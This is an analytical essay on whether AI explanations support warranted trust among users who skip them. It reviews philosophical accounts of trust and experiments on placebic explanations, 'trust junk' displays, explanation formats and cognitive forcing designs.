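# Whether explanations of AI systems can support trust among users who do not examine them

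## What it means to trust an AI system without reading its explanation

A man asks an AI assistant whether he can safely take two medicines together. The assistant says he can, then gives a paragraph of reasons and links to two medical web pages. He reads only the answer and takes both medicines without opening the links.

Many AI outputs now come with explanations. A credit score comes with a list of the factors that lowered it, a medical scan with the suspicious region highlighted, and a chatbot's answer with sources or a written rationale. The field that produces these explanations, explainable AI (XAI), deals with models too complicated for people to follow directly, and its researchers regularly give users' trust as a reason for the work. That reason is easiest to understand when users read the explanations. It is much less clear whether an explanation gives users who skip it a good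 reason to trust the system or only makes them more likely to trust it.

### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

An explanation here is information that accompanies an AI output and purports to give the reasons or evidence for it. An explanation is unexamined when the user could see it but did not read it closely enough for its content to affect their judgement. Trust is an attitude of confidence in a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user follows the output, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. Monitoring means checking a system's outputs or reasons instead of accepting them.

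Philosophers often take trust to require more than confidence. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus some "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. Some philosophers deny that software can have such qualities. It is enough here to treat trust as a belief that the system will do its job, held by someone who stands to lose if it does not.

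Users' trust in an AI system only partly predicts whether they follow its advice. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants could use an AI system's verdict, its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those with higher trust scores followed the verdict more often, but the correlation was moderate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a second account with matching figures, reports it as 0.425, which means that trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in following advice. Participants with higher scores also used the explanation slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). One participant's comment is consistent with the lower use of evidence among those with more trust: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

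*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance instead of using a questionnaire, partly because questionnaires have known faults, such as people misreading agree-or-disagree items. But reliance can also be misleading, because people with little else to go on may follow a system without having much confidence in it. The study's explanations told participants how a case would have to differ for the AI to decide otherwise, and a version that gave ranges of values raised reliance above that of a group with no explanation. When participants could not see key features of the case, this difference disappeared, and every group followed the AI in most scenarios, at similar rates.

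Neither measure shows whether the system deserves the trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) offers a causal definition of warranted trust. It begins with a "contract", the particular thing a user counts on the system to do, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A user trusts the system in that respect if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it will not. Her trust is warranted if the system's actual capability causes it. This definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure a user's trust, make the system worse or better, and measure her trust again. If her trust would stay the same however the system changed, it was unwarranted, even if the system was excellent.

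Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the system reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence such as test results, a record of use or an expert's opinion. Someone who has not read the explanation has not followed the reasoning, so if an unexamined explanation warrants any trust, that trust must be extrinsic.

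### Why reading an explanation can look like distrust

Later writers on AI took up one strand of the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust between people. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier described trust, as a first approximation, as accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will. In her lectures *Trust* (1991), she called it "an alternative to vigilance". Trusting someone with a matter means seeing no need, for a while, to check how she is doing. A client who stands over his builder and questions every move shows that he does not trust her skill, and she may well quit.

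Baier did not have machines in mind when she tied trust to goodwill. In her example, Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them without betraying any trust. The account of trust in AI known as "trust as anti-monitoring" drops the goodwill but keeps the idea that trusting involves less checking.

This account of trust appears to conflict with the purpose of an explanation, which is to give the user material for checking the system. If she uses that material, she is monitoring the system and to that extent not trusting it. A user who ignores the explanation may well trust the system, but her trust is not based on the explanation's content.

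Trust and checking conflict less than they seem to, because both come in degrees and can concern different matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust says only that, past a certain threshold, more monitoring "perhaps" means less trust. Baier herself thought it sensible to arrange a phone call with a new babysitter during the evening, but offensive to make a surprise visit. *Monitoring and Institutional Trust Repair* (2026) defends some kinds of monitoring as a way to repair broken trust in institutions, a relation that differs from trust between persons. An AI system in a bank or hospital is arguably closer to an institution than to a friend, and one person can trust it while another checks it.

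*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) proposes that explainability fosters trust if and only if it justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, and this belief causes the user to rely on the system with less monitoring. A doctor who stops checking because she has no time does not meet this condition, and neither does one who has good grounds for believing in the system but still checks every output.

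Their medical examples show that one can tell little from the absence of checking alone. One physician justifiably monitors a system little because he has used it many times, learned its patterns of error and discussed its logic with the engineers. Another monitors it just as little because colleagues praised it or because its interface is pleasant to use. The two would look the same at work, and differ only in their reasons for monitoring so little or in what they would do if the system got worse.

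In the abstract of their preprint, *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*, Ferrario and Loi allowed that an explanation might meet the condition "only in a limited number of physician-medical AI interactions". In the 2022 version, they find it altogether implausible that explainability fosters the physician's own trust in the system. An explanation does not measure reliability, as accuracy tests already do. It can help a physician examine a suspicious output, but that is itself monitoring. Explanations may also help engineers debug a model, but the improved model's measured reliability then justifies trust, and the physician does not need to know how the engineers achieved it.

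Explanations can still support the trust of patients who never read them in one way. A patient trusts the doctor and the AI together, rather than the AI alone, and an explanation can make that pair more reliable. Suppose a dermatologist and an image classifier disagree about a skin lesion. She looks at a display of the pixels that most influenced the classifier's prediction, sees that they lie far from the lesion, and follows her own judgement. The patient benefits from an explanation he never saw, and on this view the public can trust medical AI partly because some doctors are willing to question it.

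### Three routes to warranted trust

The patient's case suggests looking for ways an explanation could support trust among users who do not examine it, and there are at least three. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any study. They show what each way would require to support much trust.

An explanation can serve as a signal. If reliable systems show explanations more often than unreliable ones do, the mere presence of an explanation is evidence of reliability. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

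posterior odds = prior odds × P(shown | reliable) / P(shown | unreliable)

Suppose a user thinks a system is 80% likely to be reliable, which is odds of 4 to 1. If 90% of reliable systems and 45% of unreliable ones provide an explanation, seeing one doubles the odds to 8 to 1 and should raise her belief to about 89%. The lack of one should lower it to about 42%, and a user who never trusts a system less for lacking an explanation is not treating explanations as evidence. If both kinds of system provide explanations equally often, her belief should stay at 80%, however impressive the explanation looks.

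People do seem to treat explanations as signals. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites a study in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of judging each on its content, which increased overreliance. Any increase in their confidence was justified only if good systems come with explanations more often than poor ones do. That difference probably shrinks as explanations become easier to produce, since the maker of a poor chatbot can add a fluent rationale about as easily as the maker of a good one.

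Jacovi and colleagues illustrate a further problem with the example of a polished interface. A well-funded developer can afford both a polished interface and an accurate model, so the two tend to go together. But if someone degraded the model and not the interface, a user who trusted the system for its looks would trust it just as much as before. The same is true of an explanation that appears regardless of changes to the model. A signal can therefore give a user a reason to raise her estimate of the system's reliability and still fail the causal test for warranted trust. To pass, the display has to depend on reliability, for instance through a rule that requires the developer to withdraw the feature when error rates rise.

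Other users' checks are a different source of warrant. If each of n users independently checks the same output with probability q, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each user independently has a 1% chance of checking the explanation, the chance that at least one does is 1% with a single user and about 95% with 300. Nearly everyone can therefore benefit from the explanation without reading it, much as most shoppers benefit from the few who read the small print. Readers of AI answers may well check this rarely, and one experiment on citations measured checking directly.

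The formula overstates how well users are protected in practice, though. A check helps the others only if the checker recognises the fault and reports it, and someone then corrects the output or warns them. The formula also applies only if all 300 users see the same output. Chatbot answers and credit decisions usually differ from person to person, so each one has only a 1% chance of being checked. If 300 people receive 300 different answers and one in ten is wrong, the chance that anyone checks a wrong one is about 26%. Even that check would protect the other 299 only if it exposed a fault that their answers shared.

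Delegated examination does not depend on chance readers. An intermediary, meaning a person or body that examines a system or its explanations on behalf of people who do not, looks for faults and passes on what it finds. The chance that an existing fault comes to the user's notice is a product:

P(expert finds it) × P(expert reports it) × P(report reaches the user in a form they act on)

With 80%, 60% and 50%, the product is 24%. A perfect expert would raise it only to 30%, whereas perfect delivery of the reports would double it to 48%. A user can therefore conclude little from hearing nothing. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the system has no serious fault, and the expert never raises a false alarm. If she would hear about only 24% of faults, hearing nothing should raise her confidence only to 84%.

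Jacovi and colleagues count expert opinion as a legitimate source of extrinsic trust, but they add that deciding which expert deserves it is a question of trust between people, which philosophers also dispute. Ferrario and Loi consider a patient who hears that developers examined a system with explainability methods before release. They argue that successful tests on many varied cases would have been a better reason to trust it. That seems right where such tests exist. The explanation is useful where it helps the examiner find faults that tests miss, or where test data are scarce, as they are for one particular doctor working with one particular system.

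### Users who skip, users who cannot judge and users who wait for a surprise

How much these routes matter depends on why the explanation has no effect. Some users, like the man with the pills, never look at the explanation. Its wording and accuracy can affect them only through what other people do with it.

Other users read the explanation but cannot judge it. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning in a field looks like gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest model. Explanations can still help such people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who had no idea how to solve a problem performed much better with explanations than with the solution alone. For participants with some familiarity but little confidence, a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful kind of explanation, while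 a statement of the points for and against the answer led to the best performance and the least trust in wrong answers. One-sided explanations may be riskiest for people who can follow the reasoning but don't know enough to find its flaws.

Some users read an explanation only when an output surprises them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that some participants failed tests of whether they had paid attention to the explanations. This was probably because people seem not to read explanations in detail when the task is easy and the AI confirms what they already thought, rather than because they were careless about the task. Reading explanations only for surprising outputs is a sensible way to save effort, and it catches errors that look odd, but it misses errors that the user and the system share. It also makes having many users less of a safeguard, because whether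 each one checks depends on how plausible the output looks. If a wrong answer is so plausible that only one reader in ten thousand would look into it, the chance that any of 300 readers does so falls from 95% to about 3%.

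## Empty and irrelevant explanations: a diet app and a biased exam predictor

One way to test whether an explanation's content matters is to remove that content. If people trust a system just as much when its explanation tells them nothing, the explanation must work through its form or mere presence. A statement that is phrased as a reason ("because...") but gives no information is called a placebic explanation. The idea is older than explainable AI and comes from an experiment at a photocopier.

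### The copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment with 120 adults who used the copier in a New York university library. Just before each person put money into the machine, an experimenter asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard either an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", or a real one, "because I'm in a rush".

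When the favour was small, because the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% of people agreed with no reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the empty reason had no effect: 24% agreed with or without it, and 42% agreed with the real one. Even the real reason's advantage there fell just short of statistical significance.

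Langer and colleagues attributed the pattern to habit. People have a script for small favours, in which someone asks, gives a reason and gets a yes, and they can follow it without taking in the reason. They listen to the reason when the favour takes more effort.

The study became famous for the first half of this result. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, criticises a business book for telling readers that a meaningless reason persuades as well as a good one. That claim rests on small samples. The rise from 60% to 93% is a rise from nine people out of 15 to 14 out of 15. With small and large favours combined, 37.5% agreed without a reason and 50% with an empty one. That gap of 12.5 percentage points has a standard error of about 11, so the true difference could easily be zero.

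The post also discusses a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), which did not reproduce the result. The content of the reason mattered even for this everyday request, and people gave way less often to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", which is reasonable but gives little guidance on which to expect from someone using an AI system.

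### The diet app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea on software. They gave 30 people a mock-up of a nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose a few kilograms. Salad was her least favorite food, and she wanted to avoid it if this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

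Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones and ten saw real ones. When the app asked for personal details, the empty explanation was "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real one described how the algorithm would calculate the person's calorie and nutrient needs and build a plan from them. The real explanations also showed how certain the system was about a recommendation.

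Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, and all ten gave the mother's dislike of it as their reason. Four of the ten people given empty explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given real ones. In the questionnaire, only two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine given empty explanations and all ten given real ones.

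Results from ten people per group can suggest that an explanation makes some difference, but not much more. Suppose the empty explanations had no effect, and four of the 20 people given either an empty explanation or none would have chosen the salad anyway. Random assignment would still put all four in the group with empty explanations about 4% of the time. The evidence that empty explanations work *as well as* real ones is much weaker. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the true rates could differ widely even though the two groups' results were identical. Eiband and colleagues did not test their results statistically, and they warn that their participants, who all had a background in IT, may not represent other people.

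Another problem would remain even with a larger sample. The empty explanation for the salad promised users the best result if they took the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is empty, but the promise was relevant to a mother who would put up with salad if it made enough difference. People without explanations saw the salad marked as recommended, but presumably did not see the promise. The four who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may have been responding to the promise, and the stated reason may have had little effect.

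Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because otherwise researchers can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) made both comparisons in *Beyond Satisfaction*, with 189 people who were learning to choose the best age to claim US retirement benefits. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. Another got a useful one, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

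In a later test without help, people who had seen useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen empty ones and 2.9 for those who had seen none. Yet the first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent, which supports the worry that people cannot tell a useful explanation from an empty one by how satisfied they feel. But people who got empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got none, though Shymanski and colleagues had expected them to be.

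### The exam predictor

Developers who want to impress users seldom need empty sentences, because they usually have plenty of true facts to show. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues use the term "trust junk" for visualizations that serve to increase trust but have no meaningful connection with the model or its data. They reviewed 65 papers and identified design choices that researchers credit with raising trust, such as reporting a model's accuracy, showing where it came from and offering more views of the data. They compare each choice to a knob that a designer can turn up too far, whether or not they mean to mislead.

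Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, increased several of these factors for a model that nobody should trust. The model predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam, which they need to practise law. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. On records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it is right 93.7% of the time, while predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time. More of the Black men passed than failed, so the discrimination makes the model less accurate as well as unfair.

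Participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. They all saw the same model's predictions, with one of three amounts of explanation, all of it true. The Baseline group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model. The Model group also saw accuracy statistics. The Everything group saw all of this plus charts comparing the candidate with others on each characteristic, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

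| Group | People | Average trust score | Fairness across race (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Model | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Everything | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

People in the Everything group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also followed it more often when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). Their trust scores were significantly higher than the Baseline group's, while the Model group's scores did not differ significantly from either. All three groups used the same model, so the added trust could not have come from greater reliability. That trust therefore fails Jacovi and colleagues' causal test for warranted trust.

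The evidence on fairness is less clear. Correll and colleagues asked four questions, and the groups differed significantly only on the one about race. The average answers on gender, bias in general and ethics differed in the same direction, but not significantly. With four independent questions, there is about a 19% chance that at least one would reach significance by luck, so the result on race needs repeating.

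Participants' written comments are consistent with this. In the Baseline group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the groups that saw more information. One participant wrote that the model was fair because "it has no racial or gender bias". Nobody fully worked out how the model made its decisions, and only three people, one in each group, partly did.

True facts could hide such a crude rule partly because people tend to assume that the information shown next to a decision influenced it. The model used only race and gender, but the display covered every characteristic in the data, including grades and class rank, so participants could easily suppose that the model weighed them all. A participant who saw that a candidate had poor grades could then come up with a sensible but wrong explanation for why the model predicted failure.

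Readers also could not interpret some of the facts without others that Correll and colleagues had left out. An accuracy of 93.7% is reassuring only to someone who does not know about the 94.8%. The profiles of similar candidates showed their actual exam results but not the model's predictions, so a reader could not see that the model would have predicted that all the Black men among them would fail. The display also omitted feature-importance scores, which show how much each characteristic counted and would have exposed the rule at once.

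Correll and colleagues suggest that the amount of material itself numbed some participants into accepting that they would not understand the model, and that the university's name and the size of the dataset lent it authority. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately. The Everything group got the charts and the similar candidates together, so the results don't show which mattered.

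The similar candidates may also have given participants useful evidence, since their exam results are relevant to whether this candidate will pass, and participants had to judge that themselves. Some may have used the profiles to reach their own answer and ended up agreeing with the model, which would look the same in the data as being reassured by it.

### Eurovision songs and drinking water

Explanations with no basis in the system do not always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess from the lyrics and a short audio clip whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They then showed each person predictions that supposedly came from an AI system, but that they had set up to be right half the time and to contradict many of the person's own guesses. Half the participants also saw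 a "bogus explanation", which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

Seven of the 40 people who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw only its predictions. This difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that the explanations put people off. On average, both groups switched in about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The study found no evidence that the explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer.

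The same explanations may still have improved people's opinion of the system. Those who saw them gave it slightly higher trust scores, though only 31 people completed the questionnaire. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. People testing a scheduling tool welcomed its explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted its recommendations or how confident they were in their decisions. A company that only surveyed its users could easily conclude from such results that its explanations were working.

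In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) used a similar design and got a different result. Their 162 participants predicted whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw a prediction from a system called SAL3 and could keep or change their answer. SAL3's predictions were random, and half of the ones shown in the study were wrong.

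One group also saw misleading explanations. A typical one was that 86.36% of people with similar values were at low risk of a stroke. This was true of the records the researchers had selected for comparison, but it had nothing to do with how SAL3 reached its answer. When their answer differed from SAL3's, people who saw explanations had 2.18 times the odds of switching to SAL3's answer. If 25% of people would switch without an explanation, for example, about 42% would switch with one. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56), so the true effect could be very small or very large. People who saw explanations also reported more trust in SAL3 and more confidence in their final answers.

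Neither study put participants at any real risk, so low stakes cannot explain the difference between the two studies. People in the Eurovision study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and Spillner and colleagues suggest this made them reluctant to switch. But Sadeghi and colleagues also asked for an answer first, so answering first cannot explain the difference either. High stakes might still matter elsewhere, as the copying-machine result weakly suggests, and Eiband and colleagues wanted the test repeated with risky medical decisions.

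Implausible content is another possible cause. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which users underestimated a system's accuracy because its explanations meant too little to them. But this does not fit the Eurovision study well, since most participants who commented on the bogus explanations found them plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised a singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about. A few participants did doubt that the system had enough information to predict a winner, however good its reasons sounded.

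The most likely cause is how well people could judge the answer for themselves. Anyone can listen to a song and form an opinion of it, and participants were right about two-thirds of the time before they saw the AI's predictions. Few people can tell from a list of chemical measurements whether water is safe. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that when people cannot assess an answer directly, they look for other reasons to accept or reject it, and an explanation is one of the few available.

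Their data support part of this argument. Participants who were confident in their first answer switched to SAL3's about 10% of the time without an explanation and 14% with one. Those with no confidence switched about 71% of the time without an explanation and 87% with one. Confident people followed the system much less often, but the effect of the explanation did not differ significantly between the two groups. In the Eurovision study, so few people switched that a real effect of the explanations would have been hard to detect.

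### Explanations people misjudge and explanations they never read

These experiments mostly show that explanations can influence people who are unable to judge them, which is different from showing that explanations can influence people who never read them. Some participants in both studies did examine the explanations, at least in part. Several people in the diet study said they had followed the app because of its high certainty, so they had read at least that much. Many participants in the Eurovision study could describe what the bogus explanations were about, and their times did not suggest that they had ignored them.

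A designer could help readers of the bar exam display by printing 94.8% next to 93.7%, or by showing which characteristics the model used. Someone who skipped the numbers would miss both changes but might still notice how many charts there were, and the fullest display may have impressed some participants this way. But Correll and colleagues did not report how closely people read the display, so their results do not distinguish participants who misjudged the charts from those who only noticed them.

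## When people read an explanation: a study of student drop-out predictions

Two of the researchers behind the Eurovision experiment, Spillner and Ringe, later set out with two colleagues to study how the format of an explanation affects trust. They assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail, but found how little of an explanation people read. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* therefore became an analysis of when people read explanations and whether it helps them.

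The analysis covers 283 people who took part online. Each saw the records of 15 Portuguese university students, including their grades, family background and unpaid fees, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. The stated purpose was to direct extra help to students likely to drop out. After making a first prediction, the participant saw an AI system's prediction, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and then made a final one. Participants did not find out whether their answers were correct.

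Seventy-two people saw the prediction without an explanation. The others also saw how much each characteristic had counted towards it, either as red and green highlighting in the student's record (74 people), as a bar chart (63) or as a text (74).

### How much people read

In the groups with bar charts and texts, one of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the student's record and the AI's prediction. Only 13% of participants followed it, and the researchers at first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously.

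Some of the other 87% may have read the instruction and decided not to follow it. Following it meant giving up a plainly right answer because of an odd sentence from an AI system, which a careful reader might well have taken for a malfunction. The instruction also appeared in the easiest of the 15 cases, where every participant had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to look at the explanation. The result is therefore a poor guide to how many people read the explanations in harder cases.

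The researchers also recorded how long people took on each case. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they took about half as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed.

These times include deciding and clicking, and they don't show where people looked, which would require eye-tracking, as researchers have used with doctors. But they are short enough to show that people rarely read the texts in full. The published example is about 270 words long and takes most people around a minute to read. Adding a text roughly quadrupled the time people spent on their final choice, so a choice that would have taken four seconds without an explanation would have taken about 16 with one.

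Final choices that took under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably decided fastest when the case was easy or the AI agreed with them, so reading did not necessarily make their answers worse. Agreement with the AI is itself good evidence that an answer is right. People's first choices were right 65.5% of the time and the AI's predictions 73.3%. If their errors had been independent, an answer they agreed on would have been right about 84% of the time, and a participant could have relied on it without reading anything further.

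After seeing the AI's predictions, people raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%. They would have done about as well by copying the AI in all 15 cases.

### Which explanations changed people's minds

An explanation can help most when the AI and the user disagree. In those cases, participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. This difference doesn't show that explanations helped, because the figures include participants who saw none. Participants may also have been less sure of their first answer when it was wrong.

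Compared with no explanation, a text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 21.7) and a bar chart by 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7). Both estimates are very imprecise. The probability of switching rises by a smaller factor than the odds. For example, if 30% of people would switch without an explanation, about 74% would switch with a text and 68% with a bar chart. Highlighting had no significant effect.

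Format may not be the whole reason for these differences, because the AI system and the participants also changed between the study's two rounds. The people who saw highlighting or no explanation took part in the first round, in which the researchers had scripted the AI's predictions and worked backwards to find how much each characteristic should appear to count. The people who saw bar charts and texts took part in the second round, which used a real model that the researchers had deliberately weakened.

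ChatGPT wrote the texts from the same importance scores as the charts, but it also added possible reasons. In the published example, it suggested that an unemployment rate of 8.9 meant a fairly stable economy, which might have helped the student find part-time work. The scores could show only that the unemployment rate counted in the student's favour.

After reading text explanations, people with no experience of AI switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience were harder to persuade and somewhat better at telling the difference, switching in 36.9% of cases when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. But bar charts seem to have misled this more experienced group, who switched more often when the AI was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%).

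The researchers did not run statistical tests on these smaller groups, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the explanations that held people's attention longest were also the most persuasive, but there was little sign that they improved people's judgement. The study does not show what persuaded people. It could have been the whole argument, a few details or just the sight of a long text. The researchers suspect from their own use of chatbots that people often notice a source without paying much attention to its content.

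### When checking is worth the effort

People may skip explanations because reading them isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea with a cost-benefit account from behavioural economics. A user can follow the AI without effort, or she can put effort into checking its answer or doing the task herself. She is more likely to check if the explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task alone, or if a right answer is worth more to her.

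On this account, explanations did not reduce overreliance in many earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. For example, if an AI system estimates the calories in a meal from a photo and lists its estimate for each ingredient, checking every estimate is hardly easier than guessing the total.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was usually set to suggest the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted line showing the AI's supposed route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

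In the first study, with 340 people, the line made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), where finding the exit without help was hard, people who saw the line followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggestion.

A second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. They followed wrong suggestions more often with the directions than with the line. A third study made errors more obvious by turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. But with so few people, the true share who would sometimes follow one could be nearly one in five.

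The fourth study also varied the reward. Its 114 participants worked on large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed wrong suggestions less often when the bonus was 50 cents. The AI was wrong in a quarter of these mazes, so a check that caught every error was worth 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower one.

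In the last study, 76 people chose between mazes with only a suggestion and lower-paid mazes that came with an explanation. They gave up more pay for a highlighted line than for written directions. The difference was small, about 19 credits out of 100, which were worth 2 cents, but clear enough to support the idea that people value explanations for the work they save.

The account helps explain why people spent so little time on the drop-out explanations. In the maze, people can see an error at a glance when the line crosses a wall. A bar chart of the characteristics that counted towards a drop-out prediction does not make errors visible in this way. A participant can learn from it that grades counted heavily, but she still has to judge from the record whether this student will graduate, so studying the chart takes time and saves her little work. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that explanations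 of this type do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

Such a chart is more useful to someone checking whether the model uses information it shouldn't. In the published drop-out example, being male slightly lowered the student's predicted chance of graduating. That is important to know about a system that decides who gets help, even if it doesn't show whether this student will graduate.

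The maze studies also provide some evidence that explanations do not persuade people merely by being there. People given written directions followed wrong suggestions about as often as people given no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that hard-to-read explanations do not act as an additional signal for trust, since such a signal would have increased overreliance. The experiments with empty explanations suggest the opposite, as do earlier studies that Vasconcelos and colleagues cite, in which explanations, even those written by humans, made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often.

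However, the evidence from the mazes is fairly weak. The comparison was exploratory, and the directions could have made some people more trusting and helped others catch errors, with the two effects cancelling out.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried to remove anything that might affect trust. They called the system only "the AI", gave no accuracy figure and stressed that people could reject its suggestions. But participants practised with the AI before the main test and learned after each maze whether their answer was correct, so they knew from experience that it made mistakes. Participants in the drop-out study never learned whether the AI was right and had much less to judge it by. This difference could explain the conflicting results, and it fits Sadeghi and colleagues' argument that people turn to an explanation when they have little other information.

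### Designs that make people stop and think

Designers can also make it harder to follow the AI without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt a quick decision. One asks users for their own answer before showing the AI's, and another makes them wait for the AI's explanation. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people follow correct predictions less often, and participants performed best with the ones they liked and trusted least. A company that chose designs by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

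Everyone in the drop-out analysis had to make a first choice before seeing the AI's prediction, and many still spent very little time on the explanations. People who took longer to make that choice were less likely to change it afterwards. The researchers ask whether deciding first also makes people reject good advice. Another 150 people saw the AI's prediction straight away, but the analysis excludes them, so it cannot show whether deciding first made people read more.

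Deciding first does not reliably protect people from bad advice either. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone and then again after seeing an AI's suggestion. When their first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%).

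They then answered a third time with one of six aids, such as a display of the AI's confidence or questions that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion. The experiment provides little evidence about which aid is best, because only 18 people used each one and the paper's abstract and results are inconsistent about which aids improved accuracy.

People who spend longer on an explanation may still take in very little of it, so learning is better evidence of engagement than time is. In Shymanski and colleagues' retirement experiment, people who had seen useful explanations made better decisions later, which would be hard to explain if they had ignored the content. The drop-out study did not test whether people learned from the explanations.

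### Evidence one click away

The fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* made checking easy but optional. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims (for example, that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics). For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers chose the claims so that half of the verdicts were wrong.

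One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Participants saw this text automatically, but they had to click to see the two documents on which the model had based its verdict.

All but three participants looked at this evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. Without a real explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of the uncertainty.

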